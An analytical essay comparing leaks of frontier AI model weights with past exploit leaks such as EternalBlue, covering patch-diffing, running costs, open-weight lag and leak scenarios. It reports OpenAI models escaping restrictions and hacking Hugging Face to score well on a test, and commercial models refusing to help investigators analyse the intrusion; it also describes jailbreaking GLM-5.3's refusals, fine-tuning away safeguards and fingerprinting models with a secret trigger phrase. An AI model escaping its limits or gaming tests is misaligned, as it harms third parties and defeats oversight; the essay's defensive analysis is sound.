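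Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Most criminals can choose badly defended systems, so they don't need a model that can defeat well-defended ones.

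This difference makes a leaked model worse than a leaked exploit, perhaps much worse. Once firms had patched their mail servers, the nineteen ordinary gangs in the imaginary country could have used a model like this to look for another flaw. They would still have depended on a tool other people had made, but they could have used it to make replacement exploits, which until now has required good researchers.

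### Patches as a guide to the flaw

A patch takes away much of a leaked exploit's value, but it also lets a capable attacker find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the change. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes n-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. Skilled people have always been able to work backwards from a patch, but it took time, and most criminals couldn't do it.

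In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had automated the writing of exploits from security patches. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) describes the tool, exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. It used several AI models, some running on the attackers' own hardware. Whenever the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the old and new code, drafted an exploit for the likely flaw and ran it without human approval. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

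The same server held data from victims, which shows that somebody built and used such a system. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so it is unclear how many of the break-ins came from exploits that AI had written.

In late August 2026 attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used AI models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with AI-written exploits. In one network the intruders gained full administrator rights within minutes.

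Suppose a company takes 53 days to install a patch, the average for ordinary flaws in the 2020 Cyentia and Kenna study. If attackers need 30 days to produce an exploit, the company is exposed for 23 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 52 days, more than twice as long, even though it patches as fast as before.

Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to search for new ones, because a patch leaves much less code to examine. If so, much of the damage from a leaked model would fall on people who are slow to update, as it did with EternalBlue. A leaked model would also be worse than a leaked exploit because it could be used this way on every important patch, and waiting even a few days to update might become too slow.

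### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and let others use the model over the internet, so it could decide who had access. Even so, a small group from a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement and kept using the model afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg, which broke the story, saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

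The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and there is no well-documented case of harm from this access. But the group could only use the model and didn't have a copy of its weights. When a developer discovers unauthorised users, it can close their accounts and check its records to see what they did. It can't do either when someone runs the weights on a computer the developer doesn't control.

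David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a good argument about access, but the forum incident is poor evidence for his other conclusion, that China must already have broken in, and nobody has published any proof. There is also no well-documented public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights in 2025 or 2026.

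Nobody can recall a leaked exploit or leaked weights, but a patch can make the exploit harmless. The leaked model is clearly worse here too, because no comparable fix exists for weights. Defenders have to fix each flaw the model can find, in each product, and anyone with a copy can keep looking for as long as they like.

### The skill that leaked tools left to their users

Criminals passed over the NSA's DanderSpritz framework partly because using it took training. One early user of DarkSword couldn't get its script to choose the right exploit for each iPhone. A good AI model could have repaired the script, and might also have explained how to use DanderSpritz. This kind of help could matter more to ordinary criminals than the model's ability to find new flaws.

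Early users of Mythos Preview had different impressions of how much skill it took. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that earlier models needed more detailed and complicated instructions, so the barrier to entry had fallen. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stresses how much depends on people who can direct the model and check its results. Both can be right, because the model may help beginners far more than earlier models did and still be far more useful to experts.

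An accident two months later suggested that a model can do without an expert. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their restrictions and hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them do well on a test. DW identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. The attack was on a real company's network, so it partly answers the objection to evidence from simulated networks.

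Criminals have also handed large parts of their work to AI. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google found the exploit and may have prevented the attack.

A second criminal used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker had taken over an organisation's cloud infrastructure to run the agents. CyberInsider adds that the system later sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

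Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* connects seven incidents in which attackers used AI agents. In one, an attacker called JADEPUFFER exploited a flaw in an AI workflow tool to extort database owners automatically. In another, agents took more than 2,564 personnel records from a target in Taiwan in about four days. The incidents all involved weak passwords and badly configured login systems. The agents mostly sped up work that a patient person could have done. Tenable sells products that find such weaknesses, but the ARTEX cases also fit this pattern.

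None of these cases shows what the operator could have managed alone. Of the Atlantic Council's five pillars, a model can contribute most to the first two, finding flaws and writing malware. It can also help to set up servers, plan an operation and teach its user. It is less useful for finding a trustworthy money launderer. Many beginners would be unable to set up a stolen model on suitable hardware, but one competent person can do that for a whole group. On skill, a leaked model is again worse than a leaked exploit, and the least skilled attackers have the most to gain.

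### Safeguards that the holder can remove

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also check what customers ask for. Anyone who runs the weights independently avoids those checks immediately. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* explains that a thief could also train the model to stop refusing.

A leaked model is more dangerous than the same model behind its developer's controls. Losing those controls doesn't make it more dangerous than a leaked exploit such as EternalBlue, which never had any safeguards. How much danger the leak adds depends on what other models attackers can get. An attacker who can already get an unrestricted model benefits only where the stolen one is more capable. Many of ARTEX's users, for example, already had DeepSeek models that would help them with hacking.

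Safeguards also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI attack, it first tried leading commercial models, which refused to analyse the intruder's commands and exploit code. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Until developers get better at distinguishing investigators from attackers, such refusals may hinder honest investigators, but they would not stop someone with stolen weights.

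### What it costs to run a stolen model

A leaked exploit runs on almost any computer, but a leading AI model needs specialised chips (accelerators) with enough fast memory to hold all its weights. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs only two things, this computing power and the model's architecture, and it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so the following example rests on assumptions.

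- The model has one trillion parameters, about as many as Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025.
- Each parameter takes up one byte, so the weights need about 1,000 gigabytes, or 1 terabyte.
- A server has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, or 1,536 gigabytes in all. That leaves about 500 gigabytes for the text and code the model is working on.
- Renting an accelerator costs $4 an hour, so the server costs $32.

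The rental price is the least certain of these. Specialist cloud companies charged very roughly $3 to $6 an hour for chips of this class in 2025, and large providers often charged more. The table shows how long each of RAND's attackers could rent one server with their whole budget, both at the assumed price and at twice that price, in case prices have risen since.

| RAND level | Budget | Time at $32 an hour | Time at $64 an hour |
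|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, an amateur | $1,000 | 31 hours | 16 hours |
| OC2, a lone professional | $10,000 | 13 days | 6.5 days |
| OC3, a crime syndicate | $1 million | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| OC4, a leading institution's standard operation | $10 million | 36 years | 18 years |

The cost would stop most amateurs from doing anything sustained, and a lone professional could afford only a short campaign. A syndicate could easily afford it, since three months on one server would cost about $69,000 at the lower price, or 7 per cent of its budget. Even a model five times as large would fit on four such servers, which would cost about $276,000 for three months. By comparison, RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4.

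These sums cover only the hardware, and a gang also has to find somebody who will rent it out without asking questions. It might use a stolen cloud account instead, since the six-hour credential thief ran agents on a victim's infrastructure. But running agents takes much less computing power than running the model itself, and the owner of an eight-accelerator server will probably notice somebody else using it.

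The cost of each task depends on how busy the server is. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces a little shorter than a word. If the server produces 1,000 tokens a second for many agents at once, a million tokens cost about $9. If it serves a single agent at 50 tokens a second, the same million cost about $178. Project Glasswing's members paid $125 per million tokens of output, so a thief with only one job might save nothing over the official price.

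This gives people who have the weights a reason to share a server, or to rent out access to it much as LockBit rented out ransomware. Banerjee doubts that thieves could make money this way, because they couldn't match the original developer's prices, but he makes an exception for a model that the public can't otherwise use. Criminals might also pay extra for a model that keeps no records the police could obtain. If criminals rented a model, the police could at least seize the supplier's servers.

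Size also slows copying, but not by much. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Users can also store each parameter less precisely, which makes the model smaller but somewhat worse. At half a byte each, the trillion parameters would take 500 gigabytes.

The hardware needed to run a leaked model makes it less dangerous than a leaked exploit in the hands of amateurs and lone criminals, but makes little difference for anyone at OC3 or above. Small-time cryptocurrency miners were using EternalBlue within days of its leak. People like them would probably run a leaked model on someone else's server, or wait until others had made it smaller.

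### How a stolen model loses its value

Leaked exploits lose value as people install patches, and leaked models lose value as better ones appear. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. The success rate on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, rose from 29.2 per cent with Mythos Preview to 36.7 per cent with Mythos 5. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If progress had followed that trend, a typical leading model would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

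Free open-weight models further reduce the value of a stolen model. Banerjee argues that if they are only a couple of months behind the best models, stolen weights give an attacker little beyond what they could soon download legally. On this view, a leak makes an existing danger arrive some months earlier rather than creating a new one.

That is an important argument for expecting limited harm, and it rarely applies to leaked exploits, since nobody was going to publish EternalBlue a few months later anyway. But a model that can break into a particular unpatched server in April can still do so in December. Its advantage over other models fades, but that matters much less to a gang looking for easy victims than to a state trying to keep ahead. A few months can also be enough time to do serious harm, as both major worms of 2017 came within eleven weeks of the EternalBlue leak.

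A leaked model becomes outdated, which limits how much harm the leak itself adds. This does little to reduce the total harm that criminals do with AI, because they move on to whatever replaces the stolen model.

### Defenders with the same class of model

Defenders can use a model as capable as the stolen one to search their own software for flaws, whereas EternalBlue couldn't help them find the next flaw in Windows. They may also be able to start before attackers do, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to give them that head start. Its members included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

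Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and raised four false alarms. This may be the most encouraging result for defenders. Curl has some of the most thoroughly checked code in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. If other important software can reach the same condition, somebody who steals a model of the same class will find little to exploit there.

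Much software will not be patched soon. Owners of the home routers and cameras that Mirai infected often don't think about updates, and some of these devices no longer get updates from their makers. Lindner expects smaller companies to have the most trouble keeping up. Searching for flaws also leads to more patches, and an attacker with a good model can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw, it therefore protects customers who update quickly but may put the others in greater danger for a while.

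Google's analysts found that when attackers' agents run on the common attack frameworks without restrictions, they leave a noisy trail that makes them easier to detect. This helps defenders for now, but nothing prevents better models from being quieter.

For well-maintained software, this is the best reason to think a leaked model would do less harm than a leaked exploit, if defenders get a real head start. It applies much less to people who update late. Epoch AI likewise concludes that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, people would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

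### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Three earlier leaks show what happens to weights once they are public.

| Model | When it leaked | How it got out | Comparable free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | October 2022 | Break-in at the company | Stable Diffusion, two months earlier |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Unknown person, after a release to researchers | Llama 2, four months later |
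| Mistral's Miqu | January 2024 | Employee of an early customer | Llama 3, less than three months later |

NovelAI sold a service for writing stories and making pictures. Intruders stole its source code and the weights of its image generator, a version of the freely available Stable Diffusion that NovelAI had trained further on anime-style art. Hobbyists soon mixed the stolen weights into their own models. Some people surely made unpleasant pictures with the stolen model, but they could have done much the same with Stable Diffusion.

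Meta meant to share LLaMA, a family of language models, only with researchers it approved. About a week after Meta announced the models, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, without much effect. The biggest version had 65 billion parameters and needed expensive hardware, but within about a week of the leak a programmer wrote software that ran the smallest one on a laptop. Two US senators warned Meta that the leak could lead to fraud, malware and harassment.

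RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites LLaMA and Miqu. Miqu was an older model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. The leaked copy stored its parameters less precisely than the original, which made it easier to run. Mistral didn't try very hard to have it removed.

No well-documented cyberattack depended on any of these three models. Criminals who wanted an unrestricted chatbot had other choices. WormGPT, a tool for writing scam emails, appeared on criminal forums in mid-2023. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, a model that GPT-J's own developers had published two years earlier.

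The absence of attacks using NovelAI's image generator, LLaMA or Miqu is very weak evidence that leaked models are harmless. NovelAI's generator made pictures, and neither LLaMA nor Miqu could have broken into a company's network from start to finish, let alone found an unknown flaw in a web browser. Judging more capable models by these leaks would be like judging EternalBlue by a leaked exploit for a computer that nobody uses.

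The three cases are better evidence about how weights spread. The owners never recovered the weights, and people quickly adapted LLaMA to cheaper hardware. A trillion-parameter model would be harder to shrink enough to run on a laptop, but the smallest LLaMA also began as a research model that few people expected to run at home.

Evidence about harm has to come from models stronger than LLaMA. The attackers who connected ARTEX to DeepSeek, or ran exploit_agent partly on their own hardware, were closer to the situation a leak would create, because they used capable models with few restrictions, or none that a developer could enforce. Their attacks on banks, websites and foreign ministries are a better starting point than the years after LLaMA leaked, when little harm was apparent, though a leaked frontier model would be stronger than the models they could download.

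## What the precedents predict if a frontier model leaks

A stolen frontier model gives criminals an advantage only until they can download an equally good one. Some of the tools in the earlier cases took longer than that to reach criminals, so which precedents matter most depends on how long this period lasts.

### How long a leak matters

A rough formula for the period is

W = L + G − P

L is the leaked model's lead, the time until a publicly available closed model (one that customers can use but not download) matches it. G is the further time until an open-weight model matches it too. P is the time attackers need to put the leaked model to use. The formula assumes that criminals can switch to a new open model at once. This is nearly true of tools like ARTEX that connect to any model.

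Estimates of G vary by a factor of two. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag in overall ability at 93 days on 3 December. The best open model overall was then Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier.

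The estimates differ mainly because they measure different skills, and a model that leads in one may not lead in another. By Raschka's method, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind overall when it was released. But British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

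The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle and puts the average at about four months.

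The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The institute trusts the second figure less because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, but long attacks are closer to what a gang would want from a stolen model.

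The hacking lag is therefore the better guide for break-ins, while the overall lag matters more for work such as reading stolen files or negotiating with victims. The table applies both lags to two hypothetical leaks, using the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| | Unreleased model, posted online | Model already on sale, resold in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over public models (L) | 2 months | 0 |
| Time to put it to use (P) | 1 month | 10 months |
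| Window with a hacking lag of 6.5 months | 7.5 months | −3.5 months |
| Window with an overall lag of 3 months | 4 months | −7 months |

The first example uses one month, about the time between the EternalBlue leak and WannaCry. The second uses ten months, about the time between the first known Coruna attack and criminals' use of the tool. A negative window means the criminals could have downloaded an equally good model before the stolen one reached them.

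The 7.5-month estimate may be too long. Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, so the lead of an unreleased model has to be added. But if Epoch AI's frontier includes restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview, its lag already includes that lead, and the first window is only about 5.5 months.

Mythos Preview provides a check on the precedents. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concludes that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits by itself. If Mythos Preview had leaked on the day it was announced, criminals would have had it for less than five months before a free model could do the same kind of work, even if not as well. A gang needs only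 a model good enough to get into badly defended networks, so the leaked model's advantage may end before an open model fully matches it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training

The hacking lag depends partly on what developers of open models choose to teach them. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material and practice exercises, but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

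Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, that version solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released one solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released version failed twice as often, but Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so filtering removed just a sixth of the improvement since then. Most of the model's hacking ability evidently came with its general programming ability. Anyone who has the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

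By Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the same tasks, so the best open model overall was not the best at hacking. Another developer, Z.ai, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable 5 was then only about two months old, so on some tasks the lag in hacking can be shorter than the lag in general ability.

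For an attacker, the lag depends on whichever capable developer filters least. If every capable developer filtered as Moonshot did, criminals would have worse tools to download, but a stolen frontier model would stay ahead of those tools for longer. The export controls China proposed in October would have the same effect if China applied them to downloadable models. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. Measures that keep hacking ability out of open models make it more important to protect the closed ones.

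### A state steals the weights and keeps them secret

The Buckeye group had a variant of an NSA tool more than a year before the April 2017 leak, and used it against a few targets. A state that stole a model would probably be as discreet. Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would hurt them diplomatically.

At first, only the thief would benefit. A leading state can already find zero-days, but the model would let it search more software with the same staff. Ordinary criminals got the NSA's Windows tools from a separate public leak, not from Buckeye. By the time a similar leak made the stolen model public, they would probably have a free one that was just as good, so they would most likely never use the stolen copy.

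Defenders might not notice that attackers are using a stolen model. Symantec and Check Point recognised the NSA's work in other groups' attacks because parts of the code matched. An exploit written by a stolen model need not contain anything that identifies the model, and investigators would probably attribute a rise in one country's zero-days to better researchers. Defenders have the best chance of noticing during the theft, since RAND points out that frontier models' large size makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent.

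This prediction is least reliable about how much the thief would gain. Buckeye's exploit could break into computers, but it couldn't help write a better exploit. Banerjee thinks a model still under development would be most worth stealing if it greatly sped up AI research. A lagging country could use it to improve its own models, and that gain would last even after open models overtook the stolen one.

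### Somebody posts the weights publicly

Banerjee expects ideologues rather than states to do this. The Shadow Brokers are a reason to doubt it, since they published everything, and Schneier and others think they were probably connected to the Russian government.

Groups with servers and competent staff would benefit first, including crime syndicates, minor states and security companies. Some attackers were using the leaked NSA exploits within days, although WannaCry came four weeks after the leak. A model takes longer to download and set up, but a prepared syndicate could be using it within a week or two. Smaller gangs would follow within weeks, as others rented out access or made the model smaller. Amateurs would wait longest, though they may get a comparable model in about a year even without a leak, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for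 consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

Everyone would know about the leak, and defenders could use the weights too. They would soon see more new exploits, and attacks would follow each patch more quickly.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of the effect of a leak, because it put similar abilities on the internet without effective safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the model's refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this, but few people dispute that the model is good at hacking.

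A few weeks before the end of October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which had been out for more than a month with little public evidence of disaster. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, including one in the programming platform GitLab, and people called it Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word.

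The quiet September and the bad October are both inconclusive, because vulnerability disclosures depend partly on how hard defenders are looking and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 caused the wave. The argument also leaves out the months between April and August, when members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing it and gave selected security partners early access. A leak in April would have given attackers the same abilities before most of that work, so it would probably have done more harm than GLM-5.3 did.

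The Shadow Brokers case predicts a burst of attacks that fades as people install the patch. It is doubtful that attacks using a leaked model would fade in the same way, because every new security fix can start another burst. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits against six recent releases for about $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker read files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. During this "patch gap", even people who update immediately are exposed.

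### A broker resells them

The likely first buyers are governments with their own AI programmes. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more, though he doubts that stolen weights are worth that much. Even Cl0p's estimated income from the whole MOVEit campaign would barely cover that price.

Coruna reached thieves after at least two earlier users had finished with it or no longer needed it to themselves. A model probably wouldn't follow the same path (see the second column of the table above). The iPhone kit was nearly two years behind Apple's patches, but it still worked on phones that people hadn't updated, and no free kit competed with it at the time. A model nearly two years old would compete with much better free ones. Criminals are therefore more likely to get a leaked model within a few months, or to have no reason to buy it, than to get it slowly, after others have used it.

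A stolen model loses value every month, and another copy costs almost nothing to make, so it would make sense for a broker to sell quickly and to several buyers. Each additional buyer makes it more likely that a copy will leak. DarkSword went from a handful of customers to GitHub in less than five months, apparently by mistake.

At first, defenders would see as little as they would after a secret theft. If a suspicious service appeared later, the developer might be able to identify the model behind it. Banerjee proposes training a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase. The developer could then enter the phrase into the service and check for that response. This only works if the developer can query the model.

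### The holder rents out access

Unskilled criminals would get access to a stolen model fastest by renting it. A single competent group could run the servers, and its customers would need only an account. LockBit's affiliates had working ransomware as soon as they joined, and customers of a rented model could start within days of the service's launch.

Criminals would have many uses for a leaked model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so private AI agents could help criminals at many points, from breaking in to moving through a victim's network. A gang might rent the model for all of these jobs and dismiss people it now pays. Still, up to 59 per cent of LockBit's affiliates earned nothing from what was then the leading ransomware. A rented model would help affiliates break in, but victims could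 still refuse to pay.

The service would also have cheap competitors. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than either closed model, but at $1.19 per attempt a gang can afford many failures. The operator of a stolen model could charge a high price only during the window, and would then have to offer something else, such as secrecy or good support.

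Defenders would learn more from this scenario than from the other three. Whoever runs a service has to advertise, take payments and keep servers running, and undercover police can become customers. The service's records might show who used the model and against whom.

Shutting down a rented model would achieve less than shutting down LockBit did. LockBit's affiliates needed its developers for every new victim, but a rented model's customers could keep the exploits and programs it had already written for them, and the operator could start again elsewhere from a backup of the weights.

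### Which past responses carry over

Early patching is the defence that best carries over to leaked models, because it works no matter who has the model or how they got it. The patch for EternalBlue protected everyone who had installed it by the time of the leak. But patching now has to be faster. Z.ai's two-week delay is only about a quarter of the 53 days that organisations in the 2020 Cyentia and Kenna study took to apply an ordinary fix. The Firefox experiment also shows that software makers share responsibility, because they can shorten the patch gap by publishing a fix and shipping it to users at the same time.

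Prompt disclosure would have to take a different form for a leaked model. The NSA could apparently tell Microsoft which flaw its lost tools used, and FireEye could publish more than 300 countermeasures, but a developer that has lost a model can't list every flaw the model might find. It can announce the theft, use its own copy to search the most widely used software for flaws, and report them to the makers before the thieves have set up their servers. A company that stays silent to protect its reputation wastes the month or so when this would help most.

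Police can seize the servers of a service that rents out the model, as they did with LockBit's, and the customer records would be useful even if the service came back. Seizures do nothing to stop a state from running the model in its own data centre, and little to stop people from running thousands of private copies. The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike reduced the time criminals' servers stayed online, but the criminals kept their copies of the software.

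Prosecution has the weakest record against brokers. American courts imprisoned Peter Williams only after he had sold exploits to the Russian broker Operation Zero for about three years. A long sentence may deter other insiders who want money, but it is unlikely to deter an ideologue, and a foreign intelligence service can protect its own people.

Some officials have already stopped relying on controlling access. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their reasoning to be that governments can no longer keep such abilities out of the wrong hands, and he agrees. That is true over a year or two, but guarding the weights still has a purpose. AISI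 describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a leak would shorten it.

### Whether the analogy is too weak to use

A sceptic could object that none of this should guide policy. RAND counts only one or two leaks of a leading model, and neither model could hack well. The exploit cases are also few, and researchers chose to write about them because they were striking. Exploits differ greatly from models, in ways that could make a model leak either more or less harmful. People can cite EternalBlue to argue for strict controls or Vault 7 to argue against them. Even Lambert, who follows the subject closely, became less sure of his forecast after a single month's news.

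The objection is right about numbers, because these cases don't support an estimate of the damage in dollars or of the probability of any of the four scenarios. The window formula doesn't give a reliable estimate either, since changing L or P by a few months can eliminate a long window.

But much of the advice doesn't depend on such estimates. Faster patching helps in all four scenarios and against the open models that criminals already have, so it would be worth paying for even if no frontier model ever leaked. Early notice of a theft places little burden on the public and helps if the thieves turn out to be slow. The case for expensive measures depends more on the analogy. One example is RAND's fifth security level, which might restrict how researchers travel. That decision should rest more on evidence of what attackers do with models like GLM-5.3 than on what happened with EternalBlue.

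Observable events could also prove these predictions wrong. If a leading model's weights appeared online and amateurs were using them effectively within days, the view that hardware holds amateurs back would be wrong. The window calculation would be wrong if criminals paid a high price for a year-old stolen model when free ones were just as good.
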